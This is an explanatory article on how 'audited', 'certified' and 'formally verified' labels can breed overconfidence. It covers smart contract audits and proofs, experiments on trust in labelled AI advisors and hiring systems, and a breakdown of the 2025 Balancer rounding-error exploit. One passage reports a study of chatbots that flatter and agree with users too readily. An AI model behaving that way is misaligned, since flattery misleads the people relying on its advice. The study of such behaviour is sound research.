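# Overconfidence in "Formally Verified" and "Audited" Labels

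## What do the labels "audited" and "formally verified" claim?

A label is a short public statement or badge that an organisation uses to announce that someone audited, certified, tested or formally verified a system. Online shops, software companies, blockchain projects and AI developers all display such labels. The checking behind each label covered some things and left out others, but readers often take the label to mean that the whole system is safe. Overconfidence means judging a labelled system less likely to fail than that checking justifies.

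Smart contracts are a good place to learn the vocabulary, because auditors publish many of their reports and failures soon show up as missing money. A smart contract is a program, such as an exchange, a lending pool or a shared wallet, that holds and moves money by its own rules. It sits on a blockchain, which is a ledger that many computers keep jointly. The best-known blockchain for smart contracts is Ethereum, and the main language for writing them is Solidity. Normally nobody can change the code once it is live, so flaws need to be found before launch. Santagata (2025), writing for the audit firm OpenZeppelin, cites a tally of more than $9 billion in losses to smart contract hacks.

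### What auditors do

An audit is a time-limited examination of a system that covers an agreed list of items, called the scope, and ends in a report. At OpenZeppelin, as Santagata describes it, the client and the auditors first agree on the exact version of the code, identified by its commit hash, a string of characters that identifies one saved state of a code base. At least two auditors then read the code line by line. They also run automated tools, including scanners for known bad patterns and "fuzzers", which test the contract with large numbers of random inputs. The client receives a private report that grades each finding by severity, repairs the code, and may have the auditors check the repairs once. Publishing the report is optional.

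Audits are usually short. *What are the Actual Flaws in Important Smart Contracts* (2019) covers 23 audits by the security firm Trail of Bits, which took between one and twelve person-weeks each, with a median of four. Each audit produced between 2 and 22 findings, with a median of ten. Most findings came from people reading code, with tools in support. These figures are old and come from a single company, so they give only a sense of scale. Trail of Bits now prints the person-weeks on the cover of every report. In *Every part of the report does a job*, a sales page built around a sample report, the firm calls this the most important number for weighting a finding. It adds that most competitors leave the number out, a claim to discount a little because the firm is selling its own audits.

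An audit also does not oblige anyone to fix the flaws it finds. Clients usually get two weeks for repairs, according to Quantstamp's *audit readiness guide*, after which the auditors mark each issue as fixed, mitigated, acknowledged or unresolved. In the Trail of Bits sample, one issue stays open because the client accepted the risk. A project can therefore truthfully call itself audited while its live code contains a flaw that the client and auditors know about. Other flaws may be outside the audit's scope. Scopes commonly exclude the website through which people use the contract and other people's code on which it depends, according to Sherlock's *Smart Contract Audit*.

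An audit may cover only a small part of a product. OpenZeppelin (2026), for example, describes a two-day audit, on 13 and 14 May, of changes to the part of a privacy product that keeps a register of users' keys. The audit covered two commits and three files. The auditors found three low-severity issues and one minor note. The client resolved all four, and the report identifies the commit that contains the fixes. A two-day check is reasonable for a small change, and the report states its limits clearly. But the label "audited by OpenZeppelin" would be as true of those three files as of a whole product that the firm had spent three months reading line by line.

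The label "audited" can also refer to different methods of review. On the platform Code4rena, auditors compete for a prize pool by reporting flaws in a client's code, and *On the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) counts more than 450 audits there. The blockchain firm Nethermind offers reports that an AI system writes with no human review. Nethermind states in these reports that they are not full security audits and forbids projects from implying otherwise, presumably because some projects would present them as full audits.

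### What a proof covers

Formal verification is a mathematical proof, checked by a computer, that a program or model meets a written specification, which states precisely what the system must do. Testing shows only how a program behaves on the sample inputs tried.

The verification firm Veridise introduces its own specification language with a toy wallet contract, and a similar wallet will serve here. The contract keeps a table with one entry per user. Depositing raises the user's entry, and withdrawing works like this:

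```
withdraw(amount):
    require amount <= balance[caller]
    balance[caller] = balance[caller] - amount
    pay amount to caller
```

If the condition in the `require` line is false, the call stops and nothing changes. The owner wants a guarantee that the function never pays out more than the account holds. As a specification:

> For every caller *c*, every amount *a* and every state of the contract, if the call succeeds, then the payment is at most *b*, where *b* is the entry for *c* before the call.

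The proof needs two cases. If *a* is greater than *b*, the `require` line stops the call, so it cannot succeed. If *a* is at most *b*, the function pays exactly *a*, which is at most *b*. These cases cover all 2²⁵⁶ amounts that a Solidity number can express (about 10⁷⁷), too many to test one by one. Real contracts are too complex for a two-line proof, so engineers use automatic provers, which translate the code and the property into logical formulas. A solver then looks for a case that would break the property. *Towards benchmarking of Solidity verification tools* (Bartoletti, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2024) compared two of these provers, SolCMC and Certora, on 323 pairs of a contract and a property.

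The proof is valid, but it covers only the property in the specification. Suppose a programmer changes the function so that the caller also names the account to draw on, and forgets to check that the caller owns it. The specification, reworded for the named account, still holds, and so does the proof. But any stranger can now empty any account through withdrawals that each satisfy the specification. The specification limits how much leaves an account, and who may take it is a separate property that somebody has to think of, write down and prove.

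The specification also defines what an account "holds" as a number in a table, which may differ from what its owner is entitled to, the ordinary meaning of the word. If a bug in the deposit function credits every user with ten times the sum paid in, the withdrawal function will pay out ten times too much, and the proof about withdrawals will still be true. Ruling this out takes a further proof that a deposit raises the number by exactly the amount received. Bartoletti and colleagues use this property, among others, to show how such provers work.

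The proof also doesn't establish that anyone can withdraw money. A function that refuses every request never pays too much, so it meets the specification. Verifiers call a guarantee that nothing bad happens a safety property, and a guarantee that something good eventually happens a liveness property. *Solvent*, by Bartoletti, Ferrando and colleagues, argues that current tools are poor at verifying the liveness property users care about most, which is that they can always withdraw their funds.

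The caller may be a program, which can run its own instructions when money arrives. *Rich Specifications for Ethereum Smart Contract Verification* (2021) treats contact with unverified and possibly hostile programs as a special difficulty of the field, since it weakens what a proof can safely assume. For this reason, the last two lines of the function lower the entry before paying. If the wallet paid first, a hostile program could call `withdraw` again while the entry still showed the old amount. Santagata counts this attack among the oldest. The specification above would not rule out this attack, because each individual call still pays no more than the entry shows at that moment.

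Solidity's official documentation, *SMTChecker and Formal Verification*, tells programmers that they must still check whether the specification is what they wanted. The Ethereum project's guide *Formal verification of smart contracts* warns that a poor specification may lead a developer to wrongly conclude that the contract has no bugs. A user who sees only the words "formally verified", and never the specification, is less able than the developer to notice this mistake.

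### Certificates and seals

Auditors search for whatever they can find, whereas a certificate is an issuer's statement that a system meets a fixed list of requirements applied to everyone. The Enterprise Ethereum Alliance's *EEA EthTrust Security Levels Specification Version 3*, an industry standard from March 2025, provides such a list for smart contracts. Its three assurance levels indicate how thorough the check was, and Alliance material describes them as automated checks, manual audit, and full review of logic and documentation. One requirement prohibits compiler versions with a known bug if the contract uses a feature that the bug affects.

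A certificate is easier to compare across systems than an audit, but it does not cover dangers that are not on its list. The Alliance warns that no amount of review can guarantee security against all possible vulnerabilities, and that anyone may issue an EthTrust certificate, since nobody vets the certifiers.

A trust seal is a badge that a third party issues to a seller or site, which pays for it and displays it. The work behind the badge may be an audit, a certification, a check that the company exists, or very little, and the badge looks much the same in each case.

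### The six parts of a claim

Each of these labels, stated in full, would be a claim with six parts. The table lists those parts for the wallet, assuming that a firm has proved the property above and the developers now advertise the wallet as "formally verified".

| Part | Question | Answer for the wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Object | What did they check? | The `withdraw` function, and neither the deposit function nor the website |
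| Property | What did they show about it? | No successful call pays more than the caller's entry |
| Method | How? | A computer-checked proof for every caller and amount |
| Version and date | Which code, and when? | One commit on one day; later edits fall outside |
| Assumptions | What did they take for granted? | The prover has no bug, and the compiler translates the source code faithfully |
| Issuer | Who vouches for it? | The verification firm, which the developers paid |

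"Formally verified" names the method and leaves the reader to guess the other five parts of the claim. The reader will naturally guess generously and assume that the object is the wallet, the property is safety, and the version is today's.

A formal proof establishes a fact about the code, however narrow, whereas an audit that ends with no open findings establishes only that these reviewers found nothing else worth reporting in the days they had. How much evidence this gives about the code depends on how well they searched, which is why the person-weeks matter.

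Full statements of all six parts exist, usually a click or two from the label. OpenZeppelin's two-day report has them, including the assumption that owners who use smart-contract wallets have programmed those wallets to check signatures correctly. *Formal Verification of OpenZeppelin* (2022), which covers Certora's work on OpenZeppelin's own contracts in May and June 2022, gives the commit and lists the contracts one by one, marking some as not needing a proof. Standards bodies have tried to make such detail compulsory. The W3C EthTrust Community Group, which now maintains the certificate standard, has a draft under which a valid claim must give the date, the issuer, the level, the result for every requirement tested, and a notice that the certificate does not guarantee overall security. A proposal among the Ethereum Improvement Proposals would put a short audit record on the blockchain,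 with the auditor, the contract's address, the date and a digital fingerprint of the report. Readers would still have to open the report to find the assumptions.

### More trust and too much trust

Audit firms are open about wanting labels to raise trust. OpenZeppelin's *A Comprehensive Smart Contract Audit Readiness Guide* presents audits as a way to win users as well as find flaws. This is fine if the added trust is in proportion to the checking done.

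Suppose a reader thinks that a contract has a 10% chance of losing its users' money within a year. The reader then learns of an audit, and the checking behind it supports an estimate of 4%. Someone who moves from 10% to 4% trusts the contract more and is right to. Someone who moves to 1% is overconfident. (Someone who stays at 10% has ignored real evidence, which is also a mistake.)

The difference between a 1% and a 4% annual chance of failure can reverse a decision. Suppose a contract pays $300 a year more than a safe account on a $10,000 deposit, and a failure wipes out the deposit. At 1%, the expected loss is $100 a year and the offer looks good. At 4%, the expected loss is $400, which is more than the extra income, so the safe account is the better choice.

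Lowering the estimated chance of failure within a year from 10% to 1% also takes much stronger evidence than lowering it to 4%. By Bayes' rule, a label should divide the odds of failure by the number of times more common it is among contracts that survive the year than among contracts that fail. Going from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to 4% (1 to 24) takes a factor of about 2.7, and going to 1% (1 to 99) takes a factor of 11. If 80% of surviving contracts carry the label, 4% is the right estimate when 30% of failing contracts carry it too, while 1% is right only when about 7% do. A label that failing projects can get fairly easily therefore can't justify a 1% estimate.

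Bartoletti and colleagues score provers with a similar worry in mind. A tool loses 16 points for wrongly claiming that a property holds and 8 for wrongly claiming a violation. They penalize the first error more because it convinces users that a contract has a property it lacks, whereas a false alarm only makes them doubt a sound contract.

In practice, labels don't state a failure rate like the 4% above. That rate has to be estimated from records of how often labelled systems fail, and those records are patchy. An experiment showing that people trust a labelled system more than an unlabelled one is therefore only part of the evidence needed to show overconfidence, since the extra trust might be deserved.

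## Do people trust a system more when it carries such a label?

In the 1990s, researchers began to study how labels affect trust, starting with seals on shopping websites, and they have since moved on to labels on AI systems. In a typical experiment, they randomly assign people to see the same system with or without a label, then ask how much they agree with statements such as "I can depend on the advisor". Some of these experiments found a clear rise in trust and others found none. Few could show whether people trusted the system too much.

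### Seals on early shopping websites

In the late 1990s accountants offered online shops a seal called WebTrust, as an assurance about a shop's business and security practices. Houston and Taylor (1999) found that the seal instead raised consumers' expectations of the shop's products, a mismatch they called the expectation gap. A shop can protect its customers' card numbers, deliver on time and still sell shoes that fall apart within a month. A shopper who thinks the seal vouches for the shoes has misunderstood what it covers, and more careful work by the accountants would not correct that mistake.

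*Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) summarises this research as background to its own experiment. It also cites Kirlappos and colleagues (2012) and Turow (2023) as finding that users commonly misread web seals and relied on them too much. The summary gives no figures for any of these studies, so it doesn't show how many shoppers made the mistake or how much it harmed them.

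Studies of whether web seals raise trust have had mixed results. According to Tausch and colleagues, Kim and colleagues (2008) found no effect, while Kim and colleagues (2016) found that trust rose and that people worried less about the site. Adam and colleagues (2020) offered a possible explanation, the "trust tipping point": a seal helps a site that looks somewhat untrustworthy but adds nothing once a site looks trustworthy enough.

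### The first studies of AI labels

Early work on AI labels also had mixed results. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) found that labels can ease people's worries about their data, such as privacy, but that worries about the model's performance are harder to address. This seems sensible, because a certifier can inspect how a company stores data, but nobody can inspect the model's answer to a question that no one has asked yet.

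Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, ran an online study after publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis. Seals generally had no effect on people's trust in AI systems. Trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal, although such people may also be readier to trust a sealed product for other reasons. Participants understood verification seals the least but wanted verification the most. This could easily create an expectation gap, because people who can't describe what they want have to guess what they are getting.

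In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), one person expected an AI label to create trust "because it's approved by professionals". Another doubted that he could rely on "such a specific thing". Unlike the WebTrust shoppers, he had noticed that somebody had checked only one particular thing.

### A robo-advisor with a mathematical proof

Tausch and colleagues ran the most direct test of the words "formally verified". They used a robo-advisor, a program that invests people's money based on what they report about their finances and appetite for risk. They recruited participants in Germany through the online panel Prolific and analysed 520 people's answers.

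Each participant imagined inheriting €100,000 and investing some of it through an online bank. One group was introduced to a robo-advisor called FinBot and told nothing about any checks on it. A second group read that FinBot had been certified by TÜV, a German testing organisation best known for inspecting cars. (TÜV has an AI laboratory, but it was not yet certifying AI systems.) A third group read that a mathematical proof had shown that FinBot worked correctly. A fourth group was introduced to a human advisor, Holger Müller, who had a professional certificate. Everyone then went through the same simulated interview and saw the same description of a portfolio of government bonds, property funds, shares and cryptocurrencies. Participants chose how much to invest, from nothing to the full amount, and the rest would go into an account that lost value to inflation and costs.

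The researchers predicted that trust and investment would rise from no label to certification, and again from certification to proof. These are the averages, with the median for the investment as well:

| Advisor | People | Trust (1 to 5) | Felt understanding (1 to 5) | Mean investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no label | 129 | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, certified | 130 | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
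| FinBot, formally verified | 133 | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 128 | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Trust in FinBot did not rise with the labels. Average trust fell slightly, but by no more than chance would produce. Average ratings of how dependable FinBot seemed were almost identical, from 4.41 to 4.45 on a seven-point scale.

Participants who saw the label did feel that they understood the advisor better. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the label accounted for only about 4% of the variation between people. Participants rated how sure they were that they knew how the advisor worked, what it was for and what its limits were. Tausch and colleagues see the increase as a benefit that reflects a clearer picture of the advisor. But they did not test whether that picture was right, and the text about the proof did not explain how FinBot picks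 investments. Some participants may have learned only that somebody had checked FinBot, and mistaken this for knowing how it works. If so, this is the closest the experiment came to finding overconfidence, and it appeared in a group whose trust had not changed.

The investments are harder to interpret. The median was €15,000 higher in the verified group than in the unlabelled group, but Tausch and colleagues found no significant difference between the three versions of FinBot. If labels had no effect, differences between the groups as large as those observed would still appear in about half of such experiments (54% by a test on the averages, 42% by a test on the ranking). The median is also unreliable here because many people chose round numbers such as €50,000 or €80,000, so a few different choices can shift it a long way. Tausch and colleagues still suggest that seals may influence what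 people do without their noticing, and the paper's title raises the question of whether a proof is "decisive for investment behavior".

The averages are steadier, and the verified group's was about €4,300 higher than the unlabelled group's. Individual investments had a standard deviation of about €31,000. With some 130 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly €7,600 either way, so the true effect could be anything from €3,000 less to €12,000 more. This is too imprecise to show that the proof raised investment, or to rule out a rise that would matter to a bank or its customers.

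Participants also had no money at stake, as the researchers acknowledge. They plan a follow-up with incentives and a fuller explanation of formal verification.

The wording that participants read is a problem of its own. It included the phrase "formal guarantees for its correct functioning". Yet the paper's example of what such a proof would establish is one property. Writing *x* for the client's answers and *f*(*x*) for the portfolio that FinBot recommends, it amounts to this:

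> For every *x*, *f*(*x*) is low-risk if the client is averse to risk and may be high-risk if the client seeks risk.

An advisor that put every client's money into the same government bond would satisfy this property, because "may" permits a high-risk portfolio without requiring one. An advisor that charged very high fees would also satisfy it. The proof doesn't show whether the portfolio will make money. If a participant invested more because the text said that FinBot "functions correctly", the text would have made them overconfident.

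The text did mention one limit, that the proof does not ensure standards and appropriate processes. But Tausch and colleagues write that a system with a proven property of this kind "can be employed in real world safely". If researchers who explain formal verification to others can treat one proven property as proof that a system is safe, bank customers can hardly be expected to avoid the same mistake.

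The study's design may also have weakened the label's effect. All participants saw the same portfolio description, which included cryptocurrencies, regardless of their interview answers. A cautious participant who had just read about a proof that FinBot respects clients' preferences might well have doubted the proof. Across the whole sample, people who thought the portfolio was risky trusted the advisor less and invested less.

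### An AI system that reads job applications

The largest effects come from three experiments in *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026). Participants imagined applying for a job with a company that used MyJob, a fictional AI system that decides who gets an interview. Some also saw a certification label for "trustworthy AI" with an explanation of what it meant. Participants then used seven-point scales to rate the system's competence, its goodwill and integrity, and their own intention to use similar systems.

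In the first experiment, which had 128 participants, the label raised trust in MyJob's competence by 0.95 points, trust in its goodwill by 0.84 and intention to use it by 1.10. In the second, which had 232 participants and used the same system and label, the effects were about twice as large, at 2.06, 1.53 and 2.21 points. The size of the effect is hard to estimate because it doubled when the same team repeated the test. Both samples were small, with an average age of about 28, and the researchers recruited them through social media and direct messages.

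The second experiment also included a longer label, which listed the seven requirements for trustworthy AI from a European Commission expert group. It raised trust in competence by 0.55 points more than the short label did. Some of that increase may be justified, since the longer label gave readers a better idea of what the certifiers had looked for. But a longer list may also simply look more thorough. The experiment did not include a label with seven impressive but irrelevant entries, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

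The third experiment is the strongest, with 846 people whom Prolific selected to resemble the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. Half of them rated two high-stakes systems, MyJob and one that screens university applicants. The other half rated two systems that recommend music and television series. Within each half, some participants saw a label on one of the two systems and the rest saw no labels.

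Participants rated the labelled system 5.06 for competence, against 4.27 for the same system without a label. Their intention to use it was 4.04 with the label and 3.40 without. These effects are smaller than in the second experiment but still substantial, and they were about the same for a system that decides who gets an interview as for one that picks songs. De Almeida and colleagues suggest that people treat the label as a sign of general credibility and assume that the certifiers took the higher risks into account. That assumption could be correct for a particular certificate, but participants had no way to check.

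The comparison in this third experiment exaggerates what a label would add on an ordinary website, because companies do not usually announce the certificates they lack. All participants read that some AI systems have a certificate showing that they meet criteria for trustworthiness. Under each system without a label, they then read that it had not received one. Together, these statements give readers a reason to doubt the system, so the gap between 5.06 and 4.27 combines a gain from the label with a loss from its announced absence.

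These three experiments used only self-reported measures, and participants did not actually apply for jobs. The researchers also note that they did not check whether participants had noticed and understood the label.

### After the system succeeds or fails

People eventually find out how a system performs, and their trust can then depend on that experience as well as on the label. Tausch and colleagues therefore added a second stage to their study. After the investment decision, half of the participants read that their advisor had gained 10% a year over five years, and the other half read that it had lost 3% a year. At those rates, €50,000 would become about €80,500 or about €42,900.

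The investment outcome affected trust far more than any label had. Participants rated the advisor's dependability at 4.91 out of 7 after a gain and 3.42 after a loss. The gap in trust was about one and a quarter standard deviations, which is very large for this kind of research. Yet the text participants read had named market conditions as one cause of the result, and a loss in a bad market is compatible with a proof that FinBot matches portfolios to clients' preferences. Tausch and colleagues find this worrying because one investment result is weaker evidence of an advisor's quality than good certification or a proof. They are probably right about a single market outcome. But five years of losses would be some evidence against an advisor's strategy, which the proof does not cover.

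They had also predicted a backlash, in which an advisor with a stronger label would lose more trust after a failure. They reasoned that people read too much into a label, feel safe, and then feel let down, and they cite Lins and colleagues (2024) for the idea that misplaced expectations of a seal can turn into scepticism and mistrust. The data did not clearly support this prediction. The fall in trust after a loss varied somewhat between the four advisors, but no two differed reliably in pairwise comparisons. The human advisor, who had started with the most trust, appeared to lose the most. Mistrust and dependability showed no such pattern.

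A later experiment did find a backlash. Its figures come from *Certified But Imperfect*, OwnYourAI's summary of a 2026 study, and deserve some caution because the company sells advice on AI governance. The 644 participants used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. The system was certified for some and uncertified for others, and its reliability also varied. Before using it, people trusted the certified system more (3.53 against 3.19) and were less vigilant towards it (3.67 against 3.87).

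After people had used the system, reliability was the strongest predictor of both trust and vigilance. The certificate no longer had a direct effect on either, but it did have an indirect one. When a certified system performed badly, it fell further short of people's expectations than an uncertified one did, and this greater disappointment was associated with lower trust. This is consistent with the FinBot experiment, where the labels had not raised expectations and so could not lead to this kind of disappointment.

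OwnYourAI also reports a benefit. Among people with an unreliable system, those who had seen a certificate were better at following the AI's advice when it was correct. But using an unreliable system well also means rejecting its advice when it is wrong. If a system gives 20 recommendations and 12 are right, someone who follows all 20 follows every correct one but also accepts eight errors. A certificate that made people more likely to follow any advice would produce the same benefit, so the result doesn't show whether the certificate helped them judge the advice.

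### Why the results conflict

Part of the disagreement may come from who issued the label. In the 2024 study by Wischnewski and colleagues, seals worked only for people who trusted the institution behind them. De Almeida and colleagues gave their third group of participants several reasons to trust the label: a specialised foundation, a panel of experts and criteria from the European Commission. Participants who were told about FinBot's proof read that a computer had checked the results but not who had set up the check, so those who judge a label by its issuer had no issuer to judge. The issuer can't be the whole explanation, however, because TÜV is a familiar name in Germany and its certificate did not raise trust in FinBot either.

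The FinBot texts also stated limits more plainly. Participants who saw the TÜV certificate read in the same passage that the certificate did not ensure that FinBot functions correctly. That warning could cancel any trust the certificate added.

The trust tipping point looks less promising as an explanation. It would require FinBot to have started out well trusted and MyJob to have started out distrusted. In fact the unlabelled versions of both sat just above the middle of their scales, FinBot at 3.16 out of 5 and the system in the third MyJob experiment at 4.27 out of 7. (The questionnaires differed, so the comparison is rough.)

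People's stated views on certification also differ from their behaviour. Tausch and colleagues cite a survey analysis by Todd and Seay (2020) in which about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisors called certification or similar credentials very important when choosing a financial advisor. Yet in their own experiment, certification had no measurable effect on trust or investment. Trust ratings did predict behaviour to some extent, explaining about a quarter of the variation in how much people invested.

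Warning labels, which are meant to lower trust, can also change people's ratings of a system without much changing their behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested them on chatbots that flatter their users and agree with them too readily. Participants discussed a real conflict in their lives with such a chatbot over eight turns, some after seeing a notice about its flattery or about the effects of flattery. The notices lowered ratings of trust, objectivity and willingness to return by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how far people went along with the chatbot's advice. A certificate could presumably raise ratings with equally little effect on behaviour. Studies that measure only ratings, such as those on MyJob, may therefore overstate how much a label changes what people do.

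Finally, the experiments measured trust at different times. The MyJob participants rated a system that they had just read about and would never use, so the label was nearly all they had to go on. *Certified But Imperfect* found that a label raised ratings at that same stage but had no direct effect on trust after use. This suggests that a label matters most where people get little feedback. A user of a spelling checker soon learns how good it is, with or without a label, but someone who keeps savings in a smart contract may see nothing wrong for two years and then suddenly lose everything.

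### When extra trust is too much trust

None of the rises in trust described above proves overconfidence, because a score of 3.53 on a questionnaire does not correspond to any particular chance of failure. MyJob and FinBot are also fictional, so they have no real failure rates to compare with people's trust. Pfeuffer (2026) notes that people's judgement of how trustworthy an AI is need not match how trustworthy it actually is. An experiment has to measure both to find a mismatch.

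One way to measure overconfidence is to run an experiment in which the researcher sets the true risk. Suppose a researcher creates a market of 100 AI systems, 20 of them bad, and a certifier labels 90% of the good systems and half of the bad ones. The label then goes to 72 good systems and 10 bad ones, so a labelled system has a 12% chance of being bad, compared with 20% for a randomly chosen system. Participants see the rules, pay real money for a system and state how likely it is to be bad. A trust questionnaire would show only that trust had gone up, both in a group that answers 12% and in an overconfident group that answers 5%.

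A simpler method, which follows Houston and Taylor and doesn't require a failure rate, is to ask people what the label covers and compare their answers with what the issuer checked. Tausch and colleagues could have asked the verified group whether the proof meant that FinBot would not lose their money. Anyone who answered yes would have misread the label. This would not measure how much extra risk people took because of the mistake, but it would detect the mistake directly, even in people who invested cautiously for other reasons.

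A third approach is to keep the evidence about a system fixed and see whether people's judgement of it still changes. De Almeida and colleagues came close to this by accident. In their third experiment, everyone also rated a second system that had no label. Everyone read the same description of it, including a statement that it had not received a label. Participants who had also seen a labelled system rated the second system's competence at 3.92, against 4.21 for the others, and their intention to use it at 3.03, against 3.32. They may have learned from the labelled system that certificates were obtainable, which would make the lack of one slightly more suspicious. Otherwise, at least one group misjudged the second system, and a label on a different product influenced the judgement.

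In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) criticise measuring trust with overall ratings and no evidence of performance. (XAI, or explainable AI, means systems that give reasons for their outputs.) In their experiment with a real task, a representative UK sample of 418 people, who were offered incentives, evaluated 15 cases with an AI system that classifies skin lesions. The design separates what people expect of the system beforehand from the performance they then see. Repeating the experiment with a certificate as the source of the expectation would come closer to measuring overconfidence than the FinBot or MyJob experiments did.

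Outside the laboratory, a researcher needs to study the certifiers as well as the public. Mandal, Ami and colleagues do this for mobile apps that control smart home devices. Approved laboratories certify these apps on behalf of regulators. The researchers examine what certification has produced and what users believe it means, to find out whether it works as well as consumers expect. Answering that question requires a record of the flaws that certified apps still have.

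## Why have audited smart contracts been exploited?

In the best-documented theft from audited smart contracts, attackers took more than $100 million from version 2 of the contracts of Balancer, an exchange for crypto tokens, on 3 November 2025. Four security firms had audited parts of these contracts. News reports counted eleven audits, but at most three dealt with the kind of pool that the attackers emptied.

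### How a rounding error emptied Balancer's pools

Balancer's customers trade with a pool, which is a stock of two or more tokens with a formula that sets the price. Investors supply the tokens and receive shares in the pool. The attackers targeted Composable Stable Pools, which hold tokens that trade at nearly equal value or at a known exchange rate. One such pool held Ether, Ethereum's currency, and osETH, a token that stands for Ether its owner has locked up to earn interest. "Composable" means people can also trade the pool's own shares inside it.

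Contracts calculate in whole numbers, so they count money in very small units. One Ether is 10¹⁸ units. Before applying its pricing formula, the pool multiplied each amount by the token's exchange rate, which put both tokens on a common scale, and dropped any fraction. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), writing for OpenZeppelin, use figures from the attack to show what this did to an amount of 17 units at a rate of about 1.0581:

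> 17 × 1.0581 ≈ 17.99, which the contract cut to 17

The dropped fraction would be less than one unit in 18 billion billion for 17 whole tokens, but it is about 5.5% of the value for 17 units.

The direction of the rounding error also mattered. In these trades, the customer specified the amount to receive and the contract calculated what to charge. The contract rounded the requested amount down, so it charged for slightly less than it handed over. According to Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025), it should have rounded up, because rounding should normally favour the pool.

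Seventeen units of Ether are worth far less than a billionth of a cent, so the error looks harmless. It became valuable because Balancer lets a customer make many trades in one batch and settle only the net result at the end. An attacker could therefore sell pool shares that they did not own, provided that they returned them before the batch closed. The attack went roughly like this:

1. Sell borrowed pool shares to the pool in return for its tokens, until the pool holds almost none of them.
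2. Make tiny trades in groups of three. One trade moves the balance to the point where rounding does most damage, the next takes (for example) 17 units out of a balance of 18, and the last restores the balance so that the group can start again.
3. Buy back the borrowed shares, whose price has now collapsed, return them and keep the rest of the tokens.

The contract sets the share price by calculating the pool's total value and dividing it by the number of shares. The price collapses because each undercharged trade leaves that total a little lower than it should be, and the next trade starts from the lower figure. *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation* (Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) reports more than 65 tiny swaps in one batch, with a loss of precision of up to 10% in a single operation. If each of 65 swaps lowered the share price by 2%, for example,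 the price would end at 0.98⁶⁵, or about 27% of where it began, and an attacker who had sold borrowed shares for $100 could buy them back for about $27.

Barda and colleagues traced $63 million to a single transaction that attacked two pools. They argue that the flaw survived because testers usually check whether each operation is correct rather than what an attacker can do with dozens of operations in a row. Almost any test of a single trade would miss an undercharge of one unit.

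### How much did the attackers take?

Estimates of the Balancer theft run from "more than $100 million" to about $130 million, partly because they cover different things. Barda and colleagues put it at $128.64 million across six networks. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* gives only a lower bound of $100 million, across nine networks. (DeFi, or decentralised finance, means financial services run by smart contracts.) CertiK's *Balancer Incident Analysis* lists losses of about $113 million for Balancer, $12.4 million for Bex and $3.8 million for Beets, for a total of about $129 million. Bex and Beets are forks, meaning projects that run copies of Balancer's code.

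Balancer put the amount stolen at $121.1 million in its post-mortem, according to AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*. Rescuers protected or recovered $45.7 million of it, which would leave a loss of about $75 million. As part of the rescue, Berachain, the network that hosts Bex, stopped its entire blockchain, and Rekt's *Balancer* reports that a friendly hacker saved $12.86 million there. The early headline figures count everything that left the pools, so they overstate what investors finally lost.

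### What the eleven audits covered

DL News' *Balancer suffers $128m smart contract exploit despite multiple audits* and CryptoSlate's *How 11 audits couldn’t stop Balancer’s $128 million hack redefining DeFi risks* both mention the audits in their headlines. Balancer's code repository also lists eleven audits. The table follows that list, and its last column is based on the auditors' own accounts and the audit scopes.

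| Report | Firm | Scope on Balancer's list | Bearing on the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | OpenZeppelin | Vault, Weighted Pool, Stable Pool | Flaw not yet present |
| April 2021 | Trail of Bits | Vault, Weighted Pool, Stable Pool | Flaw not yet present, but similar rounding problems found |
| April 2021 | Certora | Vault | Flaw not yet present |
| October 2021 | OpenZeppelin | MultiRewards, Stable Pool | Flawed pools outside the scope |
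| October 2021 | Trail of Bits | Linear Pool, Stable Phantom Pool | Rounding problem reported, severity undetermined |
| May 2022 | ABDK | Timelock Authorizer | Different component |
| May 2022 | Trail of Bits | Batch Relayer | Different component |
| September 2022 | Trail of Bits | Composable Stable Pool | Mathematics library outside the scope |
| September 2022 | Certora | Composable Stable Pool | Proofs of other properties |
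| October 2022 | Trail of Bits | Managed Pool | Different pool type |
| May 2023 | Certora | Timelock Authorizer | Different component |

OpenZeppelin's first audit, from 8 February to 15 March 2021, covered the Vault, which holds the tokens of every pool, and two early pool types. The function that dropped fractions was already in the code, but it did no harm because the early pools multiplied amounts only by whole numbers, to adjust for tokens with different numbers of decimal places. A programmer had noted beside the function that "there's no rounding error unless `_scalingFactor()` is overriden". On 16 July 2021, Balancer's developers overrode `_scalingFactor()` for one pool type, replacing it with a version that included exchange rates. In September they did the same for two more, including the Stable Phantom Pool, later renamed the Composable Stable Pool, which attackers emptied four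 years later.

Brener and colleagues say that OpenZeppelin audited versions of the code from before the flaw. This is true of the first audit, but by their own timeline the July change came before the second, which ran from 23 August to 10 September 2021. For that audit, OpenZeppelin was hired to review only changes to the Stable Pool and its mathematics, not the pools that used exchange rates. The Stable Phantom Pool arrived on 20 September, after the audit ended. The defence of the second audit therefore rests more on its scope than its date, and a reader could not have learned that scope from the label.

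Trail of Bits came closest to catching the flaw. In its first review, in April 2021, it found several rounding problems through fuzzing and added an appendix to its report on managing rounding throughout the code. In October 2021 it reviewed the Linear Pools and found a problem in how they used Balancer's mathematics library. It could not tell whether the problem was exploitable in the pools as configured, so it rated the finding as "undetermined severity" and recommended thorough fuzzing of every rounding direction. Trail of Bits now says that the attackers used this same vulnerability against the Composable Stable Pools.

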